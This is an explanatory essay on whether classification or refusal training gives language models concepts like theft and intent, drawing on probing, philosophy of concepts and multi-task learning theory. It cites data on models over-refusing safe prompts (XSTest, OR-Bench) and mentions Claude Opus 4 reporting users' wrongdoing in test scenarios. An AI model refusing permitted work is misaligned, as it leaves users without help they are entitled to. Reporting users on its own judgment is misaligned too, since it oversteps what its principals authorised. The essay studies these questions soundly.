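# Does training a language model to classify harmful content make legal and moral concepts available to its other behaviour?

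## The argument in four steps, and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text. Companies turn these programs into chatbots, coding assistants and content filters, and usually train them to tell harmful text from harmless text. Some people suspect that, as a side effect, this training gives models legal and moral concepts, such as crime or consent, that influence their other behaviour.

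Suppose a company trains a model to label short accounts of somebody taking property as theft or not theft. In one account, a man walks out of a café with another customer's umbrella. He stole it if he knew it was someone else's and meant to keep it, but not if he thought it was his own, even though the physical act is the same either way. Criminal liability generally has two elements, according to the law and policy site Just Security. One is a wrongful act. The other is what lawyers call mens rea, which USC Information Sciences Institute's *Smart Enough to Know Better* explains is Latin for "guilty mind".

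To classify the umbrella example correctly, then, the model seems to need some understanding of ownership and intent. That understanding would probably matter beyond labelling. The same model may get a request for help with shoplifting, come across embezzlement while sorting a firm's accounts, or draft a plan when carrying it out would be theft.

### Need, acquisition, access, use

Written out with its premises, the argument looks like this:

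1. Need: telling theft from lawful taking requires the concept of theft.
2. Acquisition: training on the labels supplies the model with that concept.
3. Access: other computations in the same model can read the concept.
4. Use: other behaviour of the model does read it.

Conclusion: training a model to classify theft changes whether it refuses to help with theft, reports it or commits it.

Each premise can fail on its own. Need fails if every example of theft in the training data contains the word "stole", because the model can then classify theft using a shortcut (a surface cue that predicts the label without being what the label is about). Acquisition fails if the model already had the concept from the text it learned to predict, and the labels taught it only which word to output. Access fails if only the part of the model that produces the label can use the concept. Use fails if the rest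 of the model could use the concept but doesn't. This last possibility is why researchers at the USC Information Sciences Institute tested separately whether models recognised illegal actions and whether they would produce unsafe output anyway.

Need, acquisition and access together would make the concept available. It takes use as well to get to behaviour.

No canonical statement of this argument seems to exist, so the four steps are a reconstruction. One related argument appears in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, an early 2023 essay about the characters a chatbot can play. It describes a character as a bundle of traits, such as polite, deceitful or racist. The traits are complicated, but choosing between a trait and its opposite takes perhaps a single bit. Once developers have specified a good character, they need to add very little to specify its evil counterpart, because only those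 choices have to change. The essay states this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. The villain's complexity given the hero is much smaller than the villain's complexity from scratch. The essay supports this step with theory but no measurement, and it doesn't discuss learning from labels. Still, it gives a reason why a concept learned for spotting harm might also serve for producing it.

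A claim that sounds closer to the four-step argument appeared in a forum discussion in May 2025, after news that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 had reported users' wrongdoing in some test scenarios. One poster claimed that an AI can't be agentic and moral and yet never try to report wrongdoing it considers egregious. Another replied that lawyers and priests may hear about terrible things and keep quiet because their role requires it. The reply seems right, and it counts against assuming that an agent who recognises a wrong will act on it. But the original claim differs from the four-step argument because it assumes the AI is already moral, whereas a model can classify theft without objecting to it.

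Another forum poster asked whether refusal training could strengthen concepts "upstream" of refusal, such as opposing the user or lying to the user. The poster had in mind an experiment in which narrow training on bad code made a model behave badly in general. This is closer to this report's question because it concerns how training for one task affects others. However, the concepts are attitudes towards the user rather than crime or consent, and the poster left the question open. The poster also proposed writing datasets for each suspected concept, then comparing an ordinary model, a refusal-trained one and one with much heavier refusal training.

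### "Forces" or "makes more likely"

On a strong reading, classification training forces a model to have the concept and to make it available elsewhere. One model that classifies well without an available concept would refute that. The weak reading says only that the training makes availability more likely:

P(concept available | classification training) > P(concept available | no such training)

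A single case can neither refute nor establish the weak reading. Testing it requires comparing the trained model with a similar model that didn't get the training. The natural comparison is the base model, which is the same model when it had only learned to predict text. If the concept was just as available in the base model, the labels added nothing. The size of the effect also matters, because a rise from 90% to 91% would make the weak reading true but uninteresting.

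### Legal concepts and moral ones

Legal concepts cover different acts in different jurisdictions. Adults may possess cannabis under California state law, but possession is a serious crime in Singapore, so a description of the act isn't enough to label it. Anyone building a legal test therefore has to choose a jurisdiction. *LJ-Bench* (Tseng et al.) covers 76 types of crime and defines them using Californian law. In *Statutory AI* (2026), a model sorts prompts into legal risk categories, and a dictionary links each category to specific legal articles.

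Moral concepts aren't tied to a particular legal code. Most people think it's wrong to break a promise to a dying friend, but it's a crime almost nowhere. Legal and moral concepts still overlap a lot, since criminal law deals largely with conduct that society finds blameworthy. A model could therefore label most crimes correctly by tracking blame without using any law, which makes it difficult to tell from its labels which kind of concept it is using.

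The labels that companies and researchers use often don't separate legal concepts from moral ones. *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a paper on safety classifiers, lists fraud and illegal activities alongside "unethical/unsafe actions" and uses a single verdict, harmful or unharmful, for everything on the list. Training a model to give that verdict doesn't reward it for distinguishing crime from wrongdoing. If the model learns a concept from such training, it may be a blend of the two that neither lawyers nor philosophers have a word for.

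### Three procedures under one name

"Training a model to classify harmful content" can mean building a dedicated moderation model that only labels, such as the classifier in *Paved with True Intents*. This is the plainest case of classification training, which means changing a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) so that it labels content. The argument may also apply least here. If the moderator runs as a separate program beside a chatbot, what it learns stays in its own weights and isn't available to the chatbot.

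Refusal training changes the weights of the chatbot itself so that it declines harmful requests. To do this, the model must classify requests, even though it never prints a label. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes the traditional version as a binary decision about the user's prompt: comply fully or refuse outright. The paper reports that o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, answered one wording of a pyrotechnics question in full and refused another that asked for the same information. According to the paper, o3 had learned to sort prompts by the intent they implied.

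For GPT-5, OpenAI moved the safety judgement to the model's answer. During training, each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, r = h × s. A clearly unsafe answer gets zero reward, however helpful it is. Under the policy behind the safety score, the test for wrongdoing is whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, although the model should still refuse a user who openly announces a plan to do harm. This matters for the need step because judging what somebody intends and judging what a text would enable are different tasks, and the phrase "the model must learn what harm is" doesn't distinguish between them.

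People also speak of training a classifier when they fit a probe, which is a small separate classifier that learns to predict some property from a model's internal activity. Fitting a probe changes only the probe's weights, so it can't give the model a concept. A successful probe can at most show what the model already contained.

### What goes on between the input and the answer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token's position. The model works in successive stages called layers, each of which reads the list, computes an update and adds it to the list. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper on Anthropic's Claude models, describes the residual stream as a shared memory that every layer reads and writes. At the first layer, the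 list holds little beyond which token is at that position. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score for every possible next token.

This design is the best support for the access step, because whatever an early layer writes into the stream is available to every later layer. But a layer responds only to the patterns its weights pick out, so the available information may have no effect.

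A representation is a pattern in this activity that varies with some property of the input. This definition is deliberately loose. The philosopher Harding, whose criteria *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, would also require that the system use the information for the task at hand. The paper objects that tying representation to one task makes the notion less general. The loose sense is also safer for the four steps. If an argument shows that a model represents theft in the loose sense, then draws a conclusion that requires Harding's sense, it assumes without evidence that the model uses the information.

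Many researchers think that concepts correspond to directions in the space of possible activity along which a property increases, a view called the linear representation hypothesis. If h is the list of numbers at one position, a linear probe for theft computes w·h + b, a weighted sum plus a constant, and outputs "theft" if the result is above zero. The weights w point at right angles to the boundary between the two outputs. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) compares these weights across probes to see how moral concepts lie relative to one another. Probes can score well just by memorising words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) mentions the usual check, which is to give word types random labels and see whether the probe learns those too.

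Researchers can also change the activity h directly. Steering adds a direction v, so h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. Removing a direction subtracts the part of h that lies along it, so for a v of length one, h becomes h − (v·h)v. If the model's behaviour then changes, the direction had some influence on it.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that looks for many directions at once, without labels. It learns to rebuild the model's activity from a larger set of features, only a few of which may be active at a time. People then name a feature by looking at which texts activate it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a decomposition isn't unique. A feature named "crime" may therefore reflect only one of several ways to divide up the activity.

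### Decodable, causally used, available

A property is decodable if a probe can read it, whether or not the model uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small language networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs with their main verbs in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it couldn't help with the task. Probes still distinguished past from present tense about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. In one comparison, starting from random vectors instead lowered the probe's accuracy from 82% to 61%. The networks are old and tiny by current standards, but someone who finds "theft" in a model after classification training could likewise be wrong to credit that training.

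Terms vary, which doesn't help. *What do your logits know?* (2026) uses "information availability" for what a probe measures, so "available" there means decodable.

A representation is causally used if altering it changes the model's behaviour. In an example from the Claude paper, the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and it answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the researchers found a spider representation in the middle layers. When they swapped it for "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this, such swaps made the matching new answer the model's top answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

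Information can be decodable where a model does not use it causally, and hard to decode where it does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activity at the objects' positions changed the answer, though probes recovered little of the count from it. In the final layer, probes read the count easily from those positions, but replacing the activity there no longer affected the answer. Removal experiments can also mislead, because other parts of a system may make up for what was removed. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, in which silencing one brain region stops song at once but permanently damaging it causes only a temporary deficit. Parts of a language model can also make up for a missing component, so an unchanged answer after removal is weak evidence that the model never used the removed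 direction.

Availability further requires that tasks other than the one a representation was trained for can use it without learning it again. The same researchers swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, using the identical edit each time, and got Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) argues that if Claude kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the edit would have changed one answer at most. That argument is persuasive for France, but across 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 made the correct new answer the model's top answer, rising to 101 when the edit was applied at double strength. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The basic method also finds only concepts that fit in a single token, and many legal concepts,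 such as "intent to defraud", don't.

Even an available concept may not affect everything a model does. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its internal activity. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was readable in the activity in all three cases. A concept of theft could likewise change a model's answers to questions about theft without changing what it does in other tasks.

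## Can a model sort cases correctly without having the concept?

The need step is the claim that a model can't tell theft from lawful taking unless it has the concept of theft. Psychologists have argued over a similar claim about pigeons since 1964, when Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained the birds to sort photographs by whether people appeared in them.

In Herrnstein and Loveland's experiment, as Huber describes it in *Visual Categorization in Pigeons*, each pigeon saw 40 slides with people in them and 40 without per session, from a stock of more than 1,200. Pecking earned food only when the slide showed people, and then only sometimes. The people could be clothed or nude, alone or in a group, sitting or lying down, so no simple rule about shape or colour would have picked them out, but the birds still learned quickly. Herrnstein and Loveland concluded that the pigeons already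 had a general concept of a human being when the experiment began, in which case the training taught them only when to peck.

Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976), in *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, extended the work to trees, bodies of water and one particular woman. They tested 11 pigeons on slides the birds had never seen. They measured the probability that a bird pecks faster at a random slide with the target than at a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The averages were 0.85 for trees and 0.79 for both water and the woman, about as good as in sessions that included familiar slides. Memorising slides can't explain these scores. The most obvious visual cues can't explain at least the score for water, since many of the slides without water showed something shiny, smooth or blue.

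But sorting new slides well doesn't show what the birds were responding to. Huber reports that when Greene repeated the people experiment in 1983, features of the background also influenced the pecking. Huber thinks perception alone may explain all these results. That may go too far, but he is right that success on new slides is weak evidence for a concept. If slides with people also tend to show pavements, a bird that has learned to respond to pavements will do well on new slides too. Developers usually test a classifier on held-out examples from the same source as its training data, so their tests have the same weakness.

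### Concepts that combine

Someone who has the concept of a human being can use it for more than recognising people, for example to wonder how many people would fit in a lift. The philosopher Gareth Evans made this flexibility part of his account of thought in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Under his Generality Constraint, anyone who can think that a is F can also think that a is G, for every property G of which they have a conception. Clapp and Duhau point out in *Varieties of the Generality Constraint* (2011) that Evans meant this to work for subjects as well, so the same thinker can also think that b is F. Someone who can think that the man in the café stole the umbrella can also think that the waiter stole it, or that the man in the café is tired. A pigeon's pecking does not show that it can use "person" in this way.

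Some philosophers use the constraint as a test of whether a creature has concepts at all. On that test, reuse is part of having a concept, which makes trouble for the four-step argument. Its reasoning runs like this:

sorts theft correctly → has the concept of theft → can use the concept in other thoughts

If Evans's constraint defines "concept", anything that has the concept of theft can use it in other thoughts, and nobody needs to run an experiment to find out. But then the claim that correct sorting requires the concept becomes much stronger, because it implies that nothing can sort thefts correctly unless it can also think about theft in other ways. The argument now assumes most of what it was supposed to prove.

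A defender of the argument could instead define the concept as whatever lets the model sort cases correctly. Sorting correctly would then require the concept by definition, but that gives no reason to expect the rest of the model to be able to use what the classifier learned. The argument seems complete only if "concept" means different things at different steps.

It's better to treat whether a model has a concept separately from whether its other behaviour can draw on it. For the need step, having the concept of theft can mean responding to what makes an act theft (whose property it was, what the taker believed and intended) rather than to things that tend to accompany theft. Whether other parts of the model can use the concept is a question for the access step, which needs its own evidence.

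Evans's constraint is still useful there, in a weaker form. Evans conceded that it might be an ideal that human thinking only roughly meets. Clapp and Duhau argue that anyone who uses the constraint has to specify what sort of ability it requires, what it takes to entertain a thought, and how many of the possible recombinations a thinker must manage. Even people may fail the test if all three requirements are demanding, and passing means little if all three are lax. *The Generality of Particular Thought* also rejects a strong version and defends a weaker one.

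A reasonable middle position might require a language model trained on accounts of past takings to judge, without further training, whether a proposed plan would be theft, but not to make sense of "the number seven stole an umbrella". Evans allowed such exceptions, where the predicate doesn't suit the subject. Even a model that met this requirement would have shown only that it can think about theft, because entertaining a thought doesn't require believing it or wanting anything.

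### Whether moral terms have a pattern

The best argument that sorting cases correctly requires having the concept comes from the philosopher John McDowell, who wasn't writing about machines. The word "cruel" applies to mocking someone's stutter, to abandoning a dog and sometimes to staying silent at dinner. "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981) argues that if we described each cruel act without evaluative words, there might be no way to group just those acts together in those terms, however many we listed. Philosophers call this the shapelessness thesis. If it is true, someone who didn't see the point of calling things cruel couldn't apply the word correctly to new cases.

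If the thesis is true of "harmful", a model that labels new cases correctly must have something like the evaluative outlook, because there is no other pattern to learn.

But Väyrynen notes in *Shapelessness in Context* that McDowell said only that there *may* be no non-evaluative pattern, and described himself as removing a prejudice against the idea. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature. He also argues that if evaluative terms are shapeless, many ordinary terms probably are too, meaning that nobody can say what unites the things they apply to without using the terms themselves. "Tree" could easily be one of them. Pigeons sort trees rather well, so if "tree" is shapeless, either pigeons have the concept of a tree or one can sort things under a shapeless term without having the concept.

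Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to McDowell's side in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, a chapter first published in 2000. They begin with how descriptive facts change our verdicts. We hear that someone broke a promise and think it was wrong. Then we hear that breaking it saved a life, and we no longer think so. When we learn that many more people died as a result, we think it was wrong again.

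*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) sets out their main argument, which is about learning. People learn a word like "game" or "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to cases they have never met. They can't have learned every case separately, so they must have picked up on something that the cases share. What the cases share could be very complicated, or it could be a disjunction. If some games have feature F1, others F2 and the rest F3, then all of them have "F1 or F2 or F3", even if no single feature is common to them all.

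Tsu isn't convinced, and he collects several replies. One, from Jay Garfield, is that people can only learn a pattern if it is short and clear, yet nobody has stated one for "game". Another draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people take longer to identify a penguin as a bird than they do a robin. This suggests that people learn what typical birds are like, and that there may be no feature common to all birds for them to learn. A third reply, in the spirit of McDowell, is that competence comes from sharing a way of life. Tsu's example is a grown man who dances in colourful clothes for his aged parents. A Chinese observer sees filial piety, but a foreigner could watch several such performances, notice everything they have in common and still not know why anyone calls them pious.

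These replies may successfully defend McDowell's view of people, but some of them give little support to the need step. Garfield's point is weak when applied to neural networks, because they regularly learn patterns that nobody can state. And if Rosch's account is right, a model could learn what typical harm looks like and label most cases correctly without learning a universal pattern or having an evaluative outlook.

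Nearly everyone in the debate between McDowell and his opponents agrees that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains that this seems to guarantee some true generalisations from non-moral facts to moral ones. Both sides deny that these generalisations are moral principles, because they would be enormous lists of alternatives, full of irrelevant detail, that explain nothing. But a classifier doesn't have to explain anything, and a network that stores enough of such a list to cover the cases it is given will label them correctly.

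McDowell's argument is also hard to apply to language models because it concerns acts described in non-evaluative terms, and models rarely get such descriptions. They get text written by people, and a writer who thinks an act is cruel usually shows it. A model can detect this disapproval without any grasp of what the writer disapproves of.

### Open texture

Even concepts that the law defines, such as theft, have unclear cases, as cruelty does. *Legal Theory*, a Harvard teaching page, quotes a 1958 example from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, in which a rule bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. He called the settled cases the core of a rule and the debatable ones its penumbra. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he called this feature of rules open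 texture and attributed it to language itself, which can guide people only so far in particular cases.

The lawyer Lon Fuller thought that even the core cases were less settled than Hart supposed. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) summarises Fuller's view as the claim that a rule's language can never determine a legal outcome by itself. Fuller's counterexample was a working military truck that some patriots want to set up in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any ordinary standard, but whether the rule forbids it seems to depend on the rule's purpose.

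Open texture matters for the need step because it affects which cases end up in the training data. Hart observed that plain cases keep recurring in similar contexts. A surface cue works in those contexts but may fail in the penumbra, where labellers also disagree about the right answer. A developer who removes the disputed cases gets cleaner labels, but the remaining data is probably easier to sort by a surface cue. Herrnstein and colleagues similarly kept shrubs and bushes out of all 1,840 pictures in their tree experiment, explicitly to avoid ambiguity.

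Many cases of harmful content are borderline. *A Unified Typology of Harmful Content* (Banko, MacKeen and Ray, 2020) reviews how well people agree when they label online abuse. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Values below 0.667 are generally too low to rely on. In one hate-speech project, annotators who were shown Twitter's definition reached 0.3 at best. In a widely used dataset of toxic comments, with ten annotators per label, alpha was 0.45. If labels are this inconsistent, the answers of a model with a perfect grasp of hate speech would still differ from many of them, so training gives it less of an advantage over a model that relies on slurs.

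Detailed instructions help annotators agree. Banko and colleagues mention a project that gave annotators an eleven-point definition of racist and sexist attacks and reached 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, a related measure. They recommend avoiding words like "toxic" and "hateful" in definitions and listing objective criteria wherever possible. This is sensible advice for moderation teams, but following it weakens McDowell's case for need. The more closely a label follows a checklist, the less a model needs an evaluative outlook to predict it.

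A shortcut is likely to misclassify some cases that a lawyer would find easy, and these cases are useful for teaching a model the concept. The umbrella mix-up is one example, since the man made an honest mistake and is clearly not a thief.

### How far a keyword gets

Suppose a training set has 500 accounts of theft and 500 accounts of lawful taking. The word "stole" appears in 475 of the thefts and in 25 of the others, perhaps in accounts of people wrongly accused. A rule that answers "theft" whenever it finds "stole", and "not theft" otherwise, would get 475 of each group right, an accuracy of 95%. It would do about as well on a fresh test set from the same source, even though it contains nothing about property, belief or intent.

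A rule that relies only on the word "stole" fails on minimal pairs, which are nearly identical texts that differ in the one fact that changes the correct label. If two accounts of a man taking an umbrella use the same words, except that in one he knows it belongs to somebody else and in the other he thinks it's his, then either both contain "stole" or neither does. The rule therefore gives both accounts the same label and gets exactly one right. It scores 50% on individual accounts, which is no better than chance, and 0% on pairs if both labels must be correct.

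Adding a few such pairs to the training data doesn't help much. If a share q of the data consists of minimal pairs and the rest is like the original set, the keyword rule's accuracy is

0.95(1 − q) + 0.5q = 0.95 − 0.45q

If minimal pairs make up 1% of the set, the rule still scores 94.55% overall. It scores 90.5% if they make up 10%, and 72.5% if they make up half. A developer who watches only overall accuracy could easily miss how poorly the rule does on minimal pairs. The same applies to models that predict criminal charges from the facts of a case.

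The pairs can also create a new shortcut. If the innocent version always contains the phrase "thought it was his", a model can learn the phrase and score 100% on the pairs. To prevent this, the data must include guilty accounts with the same phrase, such as one in which the man thought the umbrella was his until he found another name inside, and then kept it anyway. It must also include innocent accounts that convey the mistake in other words, such as one in which he gets home and finds his own identical umbrella there.

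A model needs the concept of theft to sort cases correctly only if the data contain enough cases that shortcuts get wrong. More exactly, every rule that the model could learn and that reaches the required accuracy must respond to the facts that make an act theft. Whether they all do depends on the data, the accuracy the developer demands and the rules the model can learn. A small network might be unable to track what the taker believed, and would then fail on cases that depend on that belief. A large one might find cues that no human reader would notice. Even when a shortcut exists, a model may not rely on it alone, since training could produce a model that responds to both the keyword and the facts. Theorems on learned features are relevant to which kind of model training tends to produce.

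### What deployed classifiers respond to

A slur can be a sign of hate speech, roughly as the word "stole" can be a sign of theft. Banko and colleagues say that an attack on someone's identity may contain a slur but doesn't have to. They also list uses of slurs that aren't attacks, such as members of a group reclaiming a word, teachers discussing it, or someone reporting what another person said. A classifier that had the concept of hate speech would sort all of these cases correctly.

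Paul Röttger and colleagues (2021) built *HateCheck* to find out whether existing classifiers could identify hate speech correctly. It consists of 29 kinds of short test, many of which contrast a hateful post with a harmless one that uses similar words. They tested two research models and two commercial ones, including Perspective, a moderation tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw. Perspective and both research models mislabelled as hateful most of the posts that quoted hate speech to condemn it. This is a mistake that a keyword rule would always make and that a reader who understood the posts would avoid.

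Refusal training produced the same kind of error in chatbots. *XSTest* (2023), also by Röttger and colleagues, has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. One safe prompt asks how to "kill" a Python process, which means to stop a program. Meta's Llama 2, with its standard instructions, refused 38% of the safe prompts outright, while GPT-4 refused about 6%. Meta and OpenAI had both trained their models to refuse harmful requests, so such training evidently doesn't by itself determine how much a model relies on alarming words.

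*OR-Bench* (Cui and colleagues, 2025) did this on a much larger scale. The researchers had a language model write harmful requests and rewrite them as harmless ones that still looked suspicious. Other models filtered out any that were still harmful, leaving 80,000 prompts in ten categories. The researchers then compared how 32 models responded to the harmless prompts and to harmful ones. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation close to 0.9 (1 would mean the two rankings were identical).

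We would expect this correlation if the models judged requests by similar surface cues and differed mainly in how suspicious a request had to look before they refused it. A model that understood harm better than the others would break the pattern by refusing more of the harmful prompts and fewer of the harmless ones. This reading is open to some doubt, because language models decided which prompts counted as harmless, and they may have made the same mistakes as the models under test. A model might also refuse borderline requests that it correctly judges to be probably innocent, because its developer wanted it to be cautious. And the models are a few generations old, and developers have worked on over-refusal since. Still, the wording of the pyrotechnics question swayed even OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model than Llama 2. OpenAI says o3 inferred intent, which is closer to applying a legal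 concept than spotting a keyword is, but o3 had only the wording to infer it from.

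## What learning from labels does to a network's features

Even if a developer removes every shortcut from the training data and a network learns the true boundary between theft and lawful taking, the network may not contain the concepts that make up theft, such as intent. The mathematics supports inferring these concepts from the learned boundary under some conditions, but training on a single yes/no label doesn't meet those conditions.

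### Two facts and one label

A simplified version of the umbrella example has two yes/no facts. Fact a is that the man takes somebody else's umbrella, and fact i is that he means to steal one. All four combinations are equally likely, and a case counts as theft when both facts hold (theft = a AND i).

Imagine that the network's last layer keeps the answer to "is this theft?" and nothing else, and that someone tries to work out the man's intent from that layer. If the answer is yes, he meant to steal. If it is no, three equally likely cases remain: he took the umbrella by mistake, he meant to steal one but left without it, or he did neither. He had no intent to steal in two of the three, so the best guess is "no intent", which is right two thirds of the time. Overall, the guesses are right in

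1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 75%

of cases, where a coin flip would get 50%. The same sum gives 75% for taking.

Now the developer adds a second label, "accidental taking", which means a AND NOT i. If either label is yes, the man took an umbrella, and if both are no, he didn't, so taking is fully recoverable. The labels also determine intent in the half of cases where he took an umbrella. In the other half, a guess about intent has a 1/2 chance of being right, so accuracy on intent is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 75% again. A third label, "attempt" (i AND NOT a), separates the two cases where he didn't take an umbrella, which makes both facts fully recoverable.

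| Labels the network keeps | Taking recoverable | Intent recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Theft | 75% | 75% |
| Theft, accidental taking | 100% | 75% |
| Theft, accidental taking, attempt | 100% | 100% |

The second label adds information about intent that is not reflected in the accuracy figure. Whether the man meant to steal is one bit of information. The theft label alone supplies about 0.31 bits of it, and the two labels together supply 0.5 bits.

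A real network might keep more than a yes or no. It could measure how much a case resembles theft by adding a and i, then answer "theft" when the total is above 1.5. But a total of 1 is equally likely to mean an accident or an attempt, so anyone inferring intent from the total is right in only 75% of cases, the same as with the label alone.

The network has to represent intent to label takings correctly, because changing the intent behind a taking changes the correct label. But when the man takes nothing, the correct label is "not theft" whatever he intended, so the network doesn't have to represent his intent. This matters for the four-step argument because a person who asks a chatbot for help with a theft hasn't taken anything yet, so the theft label doesn't depend on that person's intent.

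So one yes/no boundary doesn't force a network to keep the concepts that define it, while enough varied labels can.

### What several tasks guarantee

In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) showed the same effect in simulated networks. They described each case by five continuous variables and scrambled these into an input with close to 200 dimensions. They then trained networks on yes/no tasks, each defined by a random flat boundary through the five-dimensional space. To see what a network had learned, they trained a linear classifier on the network's features to do a new task, using cases from one half of the space, and tested it on the other half.

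After training on one task, the network's representation collapsed onto a single line, and the reader did poorly. After eight tasks, the reader was more than 90% correct on the half of the space it hadn't seen. Johnston and Fusi explain this with a simplified loss, the quantity that training reduces:

L = ½ Σ [sign(Ax) − W r(x)]²

Here x is the list of hidden variables, the rows of A define the tasks, and sign(Ax) is the list of correct answers. The network's representation is r(x), and W turns it into outputs. The network lowers the loss by making r(x) a linear function of the correct answers. With P tasks and D variables, those answers vary along roughly min(P, D) dimensions. So with five variables, one task strengthens one dimension, and five or more tasks strengthen all five.

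The tasks must depend on the variables systematically. When Johnston and Fusi divided the space into a grid and randomly labelled each cell "yes" or "no", the networks didn't recover the variables, even with 15 such tasks. But networks that learned 15 ordinary tasks alongside 45 grid tasks still represented the variables well. This is encouraging for teaching a model legal concepts, because criminal law mixes both kinds of task. Theft, fraud and burglary all involve intent, whereas a schedule of banned substances can look rather like a random grid.

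The networks needed 14 tasks instead of eight to pass 90% when the tasks applied only in part of the space. Intent to steal is similar, in that it affects the theft label only when someone takes something.

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) proved a version of this pattern in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*. Their network receives noisy observations of D hidden variables and estimates the probability of "yes" for each of several tasks. They assume that these probabilities are correct, that each task has a straight boundary between "yes" and "no", and that the boundaries together involve every dimension, which requires at least D tasks. Under these assumptions, the network's internal state must contain the best estimate of all D variables. With common output functions, a linear readout can approximately recover that estimate.

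The proof works a little like finding a position on a map from distances. A probability near 50% means that a case lies close to the boundary, and one near 100% means that it lies far inside. With two variables, the distance from one boundary leaves a whole line of possible positions, but distances from two boundaries that aren't parallel leave a single point. In symbols, the estimate is

μ = (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ(σ/√t · Φ⁻¹(Ŷ) + b)

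where Ŷ lists the probabilities, Φ⁻¹ converts each one into a distance measured in units of noise, C and b hold the directions and offsets of the boundaries, σ is the amount of noise and t is the number of observations. The inverse (CᵀC)⁻¹ exists only if the boundaries cover all D dimensions. A single "harmful" label gives C one row, so the formula fails as soon as harm depends on two independent facts.

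The theorem requires noise because without it every probability would be 0 or 1 and could not be used to work out distance. Uncertain cases can therefore help a network learn the underlying variables, even though a developer might want to remove them from the training data.

The experiments agree well with the theory. Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks on two variables, then trained a linear reader on three quarters of the space. The reader explained 96% of the variation in the remaining quarter, compared with 97% when it was trained on the whole space. Small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, already did well when the number of tasks equalled the number of variables.

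Theft fits this theorem only loosely. If the evidence for taking and for intent comes in degrees, theft occupies a corner of the space rather than one side of a straight line. The proof extends to gently curved boundaries, but not to sharp corners. Real classifiers also make mistakes, but Vafidis and colleagues show that errors in the recovered variables shrink as the number of tasks grows, provided the mistakes are independent and average to zero.

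### Choosing one label from a list

Developers often train a classifier to choose one label from a list instead of answering several questions about the same case. In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) proved that, under certain assumptions, a network trained this way learns features h that are a linear function of the hidden variables z of each case. The proof assumes that each class c has a vector v_c, and that the z of its cases scatter around that vector with probability proportional to exp(κ v_c·z), where a larger κ means a tighter cluster. It also assumes that the classes are equally common, their vectors spread across all d dimensions, each input corresponds to only one z, and training reaches the lowest possible loss.

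The key step compares two classes, a and b. At the lowest loss, the difference between their scores must match the difference in how likely the two classes are to produce the case:

β(w_a − w_b)·h = κ(v_a − v_b)·z

where w_a and w_b are the classifier's weights and β is a scaling factor. Each pair of classes gives an equation like this, and enough of them determine every direction in z. That takes at least d + 1 classes. "Theft" and "not theft" provide only one equation, which fixes one combination of the facts and leaves the rest open.

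By this count, two facts would require three classes. But the theorem also requires each class to form a single cluster, so "theft", "accidental taking" and "everything else" wouldn't satisfy it, because "everything else" mixes attempted thefts with innocent visits to the café. "Harmful" is probably a much more mixed class, since a moderation dataset may use that one label for fraud, threats and instructions for making weapons.

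In simulations with five variables and 100 classes, a linear reader recovered 99.8% of the variation in the hidden variables. This fell to 82.1% with 20 variables and to 65.5% when each class formed a very tight cluster. Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks to classify objects in images and found that a linear reader could recover facts that weren't in the labels. In one set of real photographs, its estimates of the object's horizontal position had a correlation of 0.83 with the true position, compared with 0.14 for estimates from the raw pixels. Raw pixels are a weak baseline, though. An untrained network with the same architecture might also have done better than raw pixels, so we can't credit the whole improvement to the labels.

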